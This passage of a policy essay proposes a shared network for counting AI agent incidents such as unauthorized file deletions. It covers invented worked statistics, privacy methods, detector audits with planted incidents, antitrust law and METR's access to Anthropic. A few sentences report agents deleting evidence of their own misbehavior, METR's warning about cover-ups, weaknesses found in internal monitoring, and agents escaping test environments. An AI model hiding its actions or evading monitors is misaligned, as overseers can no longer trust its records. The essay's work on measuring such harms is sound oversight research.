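| Sentinel | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Insurers and health systems hold the records | Developers hold the logs, along with cloud companies that run models for others |
| Common tables of enrollment, drugs and diagnoses | Common tables of sessions, model versions, permissions and outcomes |
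| Operations Center writes programs and combines the answers | A center independent of the developers does the same |
| Partners return summary tables | Developers return counts of incidents and sessions |
| Reviewers read a sample of medical charts | Reviewers read a sample of logs without users' names |

Developers would first have to agree whether a session is a single request or, say, a whole day's work by an agent. A session table could record the date, the product, the exact model version and the agent's permissions. A separate table would list outcomes, such as a deleted file or an unauthorized payment, and how the developer discovered each one.

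Developers also need an equivalent of the enrollment table, because they can say that nothing went wrong in a session only if they kept the log and could inspect it. Some business customers may not let the developer keep logs. The program should leave those sessions out, because counting them as free of incidents would make the incident rate look lower than it is.

The center would need technical skill and the trust of competing companies. One candidate is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models and already handles secrets from several developers. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A university or a government institute could also serve as the center.

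Reviewers would still need to read some logs. In the rotavirus study, reviewers confirmed fewer than half of the cases whose charts they read, and software that searches for AI incidents will make mistakes too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that incident reports mostly rely on public information, which leaves out sensitive evidence such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). A developer could pull the logs of a random sample of flagged sessions, remove the names and let the center's reviewers read them on the developer's computers.

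### An example: files deleted without permission

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often AI agents delete users' files without permission. Three invented developers run the center's program on the same three months of sessions:

| Developer | Public reports | Incidents in the logs | Sessions (millions) | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
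| C | 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 85 | 25 | 3.4 |

A looks by far the worst in the public reports, with 30 of the 36, but it has the lowest incident rate. It has more reports mostly because it has many more sessions. Half of its incidents also led to a report, compared with a third of B's and a tenth of C's, perhaps because journalists pay more attention to the best-known company.

The differences between the rates could partly be due to chance. B's rate is 1.67 times A's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.94, so B's agents may be no worse than A's. Neither of the smaller developers, B and C, had enough incidents to show a difference alone. Together they had 25 incidents in 5 million sessions. Their combined rate is also 1.67 times A's, but with a narrower interval, from 1.05 to 2.66.

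The ranking is also valid only if the three developers' software finds the same share of incidents. If A's detector catches only half of its incidents, A had 120, or 6 per million sessions, and moves from the lowest rate to the highest. A developer that paid for a better detector would report more incidents, which would make its product look more dangerous.

The choice of denominator can also reverse the ranking, because an agent can't delete files it has no access to. Suppose the agent had file access in only 5 million of A's 20 million sessions, compared with 2.5 million of B's 3 million and all of C's. Even if every detector is perfect, the rates per million sessions with access are 12 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C. The regulator might want both sets of figures. The rates in the table measure how often a typical session goes wrong, while the rates for sessions with file access are a better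 guide to how an agent behaves when it can do damage.

### Protecting users' conversations

Logs can contain medical questions, trade secrets and other things users expect to stay private. Computer scientists call the general approach behind Sentinel *federated analytics*, and *Federated Analytics* (2023) gives hospitals and banks as examples of institutions that could use it. But *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) warns that hiding the raw data does not formally guarantee privacy, since a summary can still identify someone.

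Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. According to *Clio* (2024), the tool uses an AI model to remove personal details and reports only on groups above a strict minimum size. This works well for learning what large numbers of people use a chatbot for, but it is less suited to rare harms, for the same reason that hiding small counts can ruin a drug study. If C's ten incidents were spread across four model versions, a rule that hid every count below five might hide all of them.

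Detecting rare incidents also requires a very accurate classifier. Suppose a detector catches every one of A's 60 incidents but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of its other sessions. It would raise about 2,000 false alarms in 20 million sessions, so 97% of the sessions it flagged would be harmless. A tool that sorts conversations into topics very well could still fail at detecting rare incidents.

Clio's safeguards also don't amount to a mathematical proof that nobody can learn about a particular user. Researchers have since tried to provide one, in work such as *Urania* and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025). The usual standard is *differential privacy*, which limits how much one person's records can affect a published result. For any two sets of data that differ only in one person's records, and any possible result:

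P(result from one set) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the other)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. When ε is 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's records as without them. The developer achieves this for a count by adding random noise before sending it. If each user has at most one incident, the standard method with ε = 1 changes the count by no more than 3 in 95% of cases. B's count of 15 incidents would usually become 12 to 18, and its rate 4 to 6 per million. The noise adds less uncertainty than chance already does.

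The privacy loss adds up with each question the center asks about the same people. If it split a total ε of 1 evenly over ten questions, each would get an ε of 0.1, and the noise could change each count by up to 30, which would make B's figure useless. Investigators often need several rounds of analysis to track down confounding, so they would have to choose their questions carefully or accept less privacy.

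Since B already holds its own users' logs, it makes more sense for B to count the incidents exactly and add noise once, to the total. The alternative is *local* differential privacy, in which each person's device alters the answer before anyone else sees it. With ε = 1 and 3 million of B's sessions, the typical error in the total would then be about 1,700 incidents, and the real 15 would be impossible to find.

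*Secure aggregation* protects the developers instead of the users. It lets the center learn a total without learning what each company contributed. Each pair of developers secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose the numbers are 400 for A and B, 250 for A and C, and 130 for B and C:

| Developer | True count | Calculation | Number sent to the center |
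|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 + 400 + 250 | 710 |
| B | 15 | 15 − 400 + 130 | −255 |
| C | 10 | 10 − 250 − 130 | −370 |
| Total | 85 | | 85 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the center gets the right total. Real systems use much larger random numbers. The developers could combine their session counts in the same way, and the center could then publish a rate of 3.4 per million. But two of the three developers could work out the third's count by sharing their information with each other.

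Nobody at the center could see that A's rate differed from the others, or correct for A's poor detector. OMOP's experiments showed how misleading an average can be when the databases behind it give different results. Secure aggregation is therefore a reasonable way to measure how common a problem is across the industry, but it is poorly suited to identifying whose product has it.

### When the maker of the product keeps the records

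Unlike Sentinel's insurers, AI developers would be reporting on their own products. They could define incidents narrowly, neglect their detectors, or find a technical reason to decline an awkward question. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish any of this from a good safety record.

The center could reduce the problem by writing the detector itself, so that every developer runs the same code. It would still have to test the detector at each company, because the same software may do worse on one company's logs than on another's. Reading flagged sessions shows how many are false alarms but not how many incidents the detector missed. Reading random unflagged sessions hardly helps, because missed incidents can be so rare. If A missed 60 incidents in 20 million sessions, a reviewer who read 10,000 of those sessions would have a 97% chance of finding none.

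A better test is to plant incidents. The center could stage 100 sessions in which an agent deletes files without permission, mix them in with A's real logs and count how many the detector finds. If it finds 50, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 40% to 60%, and A's true rate is probably between 5 and 7.5 per million. A must not be able to tell which sessions are staged. They also have to resemble real incidents, because unusually obvious ones would inflate the measured detection rate.

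Planted incidents would also partly make up for the lack of established harms to use as positive controls. OMOP could take its positive controls from drug labels and reference books, but there is no agreed list of the harms that AI systems are known to cause in real use, or of how often they cause them.

Negative controls are easier to find. An agent that can only read files cannot delete them, so any deletion the detector reports in a read-only session is a false alarm. If B's detector flagged 2 read-only sessions per million, and false alarms were equally common in other sessions, B's true rate would be closer to 3 per million than to 5. False alarms may well be more common when agents do more with files, so one control is not enough. With dozens of negative controls, researchers could try the empirical calibration that OHDSI uses in drug studies.

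The center could also ask customers, who have no stake in the result. Companies that use AI agents know when files go missing and may have backups that prove it. They could report incidents and sessions from their own records, as hospitals are starting to do with medical AI. The Paragon Health Institute has proposed regular checks of medical AI devices that would keep the manufacturer's code hidden from the hospital and the patients' data hidden from the manufacturer. Comparing customers' counts with a developer's would be a useful audit, although large companies would probably keep better records than individual users.

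### Short-lived models, lost logs and harms elsewhere

A drug stays chemically the same for decades, but a developer may replace a model after a few months and change its instructions or safeguards before then, so each version has fewer sessions to study. As with drugs, detecting a doubled risk takes about 55 events across the two groups. If B's old version deletes files in 5 sessions per million and its new one in 10, B would need about 3.7 million sessions with each version to see 55 events, more than it had in total.

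Because versions change often, a developer can also assign users at random to the old or the new one for a few weeks, an opportunity insurers never have. The two groups should then be alike, so a difference in their incident rates would be much stronger evidence than any comparison between the customers of A and B.

Developers also delete logs, often to protect users. They could fill in the session and outcome tables before deleting the text, but reviewers would then have nothing to read if a question came up later. An agent might also tamper with the evidence. If it deleted a user's files without permission, it might delete the record of it too, and the developer would then count the session as harmless. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehavior, and said that developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems.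 That month it also reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities.

Many harms never appear in a log. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the developer sees the advice but not any hospital visit that follows. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that monitoring should ideally extend to health outcomes, but that this may be difficult because organizations keep their data separate. Slow harms are even harder to detect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependence on a chatbot or gradual emotional harm rarely produces a single event to report.

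With users' consent, researchers could link their logs to their medical records, much as Sentinel links insurance claims to clinical records. But users who consent may differ from those who don't, and probably few would want a chatbot company and a hospital to share information about them. It seems sensible for a query network to start with harms that happen inside the session, such as deleted files, unauthorized purchases and attempts to break into other systems.

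### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows what an outside group can learn inside a developer, and what it may not be able to publish. METR was studying how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than measuring incidents. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and could interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

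Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. According to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions.

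METR used that freedom to criticize the company. It compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data, and said the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. An outsider who sees the private evidence can tell the public when a company's account is misleading, even if the evidence stays secret.

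But METR depends on the companies to let it in. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that developers give it free access to their models. In an earlier pilot, METR studied the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the group's need for good relationships with companies affected the pilot's design, including the offer of a "silent exit", which presumably let a company withdraw without METR announcing it.

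If developers could leave the network without public notice, its comparisons could not be trusted, because those with the worst results would have the most reason to leave. The center should at least name every company it asked and say which ones did not answer. Before anyone runs the program, developers could also agree on the exact table the center will publish. They would still have a say in what becomes public, but they could not remove a bad result. Anthropic's redactions of training methods, which a rival could copy, seem easier to justify than redacting a count of deleted files would be.

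A legal duty to answer would be stronger than any agreement. Common Dreams quotes two experts who want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face breach had OpenAI's consent. Such a body would investigate single incidents, but Congress could give similar power to whoever runs a query network.

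### Antitrust law

AI developers are competitors, and American antitrust law restricts the information that competitors can exchange, even through a third party. The Justice Department accused Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers and sent them reports, of spreading sensitive information that helped the producers raise prices and cut output. The department recently settled the case, according to the American Action Forum (2026), a think tank. On March 25, 2026, it also filed a statement in a lawsuit over turkey producers' use of Agri Stats, but took no position on who should win (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

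Companies used to have clearer rules for exchanging information. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes a "safe harbor" that the two agencies long recognized for such exchanges. It required, among other things, that a third party manage the collection, that the data be more than three months old and that at least five companies take part. The agencies have withdrawn the policy statements that contained it. In December 2024, they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. According to the American Action Forum, they asked the public on February 23, 2026, what should replace those guidelines and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions in the meantime.

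The example with three developers would not have qualified for the old safe harbor, which required five. The three-month delay would also be awkward for safety work, since a developer may want to warn others about a dangerous fault the same day. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the agencies have previously considered properly structured exchanges of technical information about cyber threats unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A warning about how an agent escaped its test environment seems fairly similar, though the agencies might not treat it the same way.

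Incident rates are probably much less risky to share than prices. Knowing how often a rival's agent deletes files would not help a developer charge more, and might push it to improve its own agent. Session counts are more sensitive because they show how much business each company has and how fast it is growing. The center could keep the counts secret and publish only the rates.

Hiding the count behind a published rate is difficult, because the rate should come with a confidence interval, which reveals the count. Developer A's rate of 3 per million has a 95% interval from about 2.3 to 3.9. Anyone who knows the usual formula can work out from these figures that A had about 60 incidents in about 20 million sessions. The center could round the numbers more or put each developer into a broad band, but the results would be less precise.

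A regulator could avoid some of the legal risk by asking the questions itself and receiving the answers directly, so the developers would not have to show one another anything. They would still have to agree on a common log format, which is an ordinary kind of technical standard. An agreement to withdraw or delay models above a certain incident rate would restrict what they sell, so they would need much more careful legal advice before making one.
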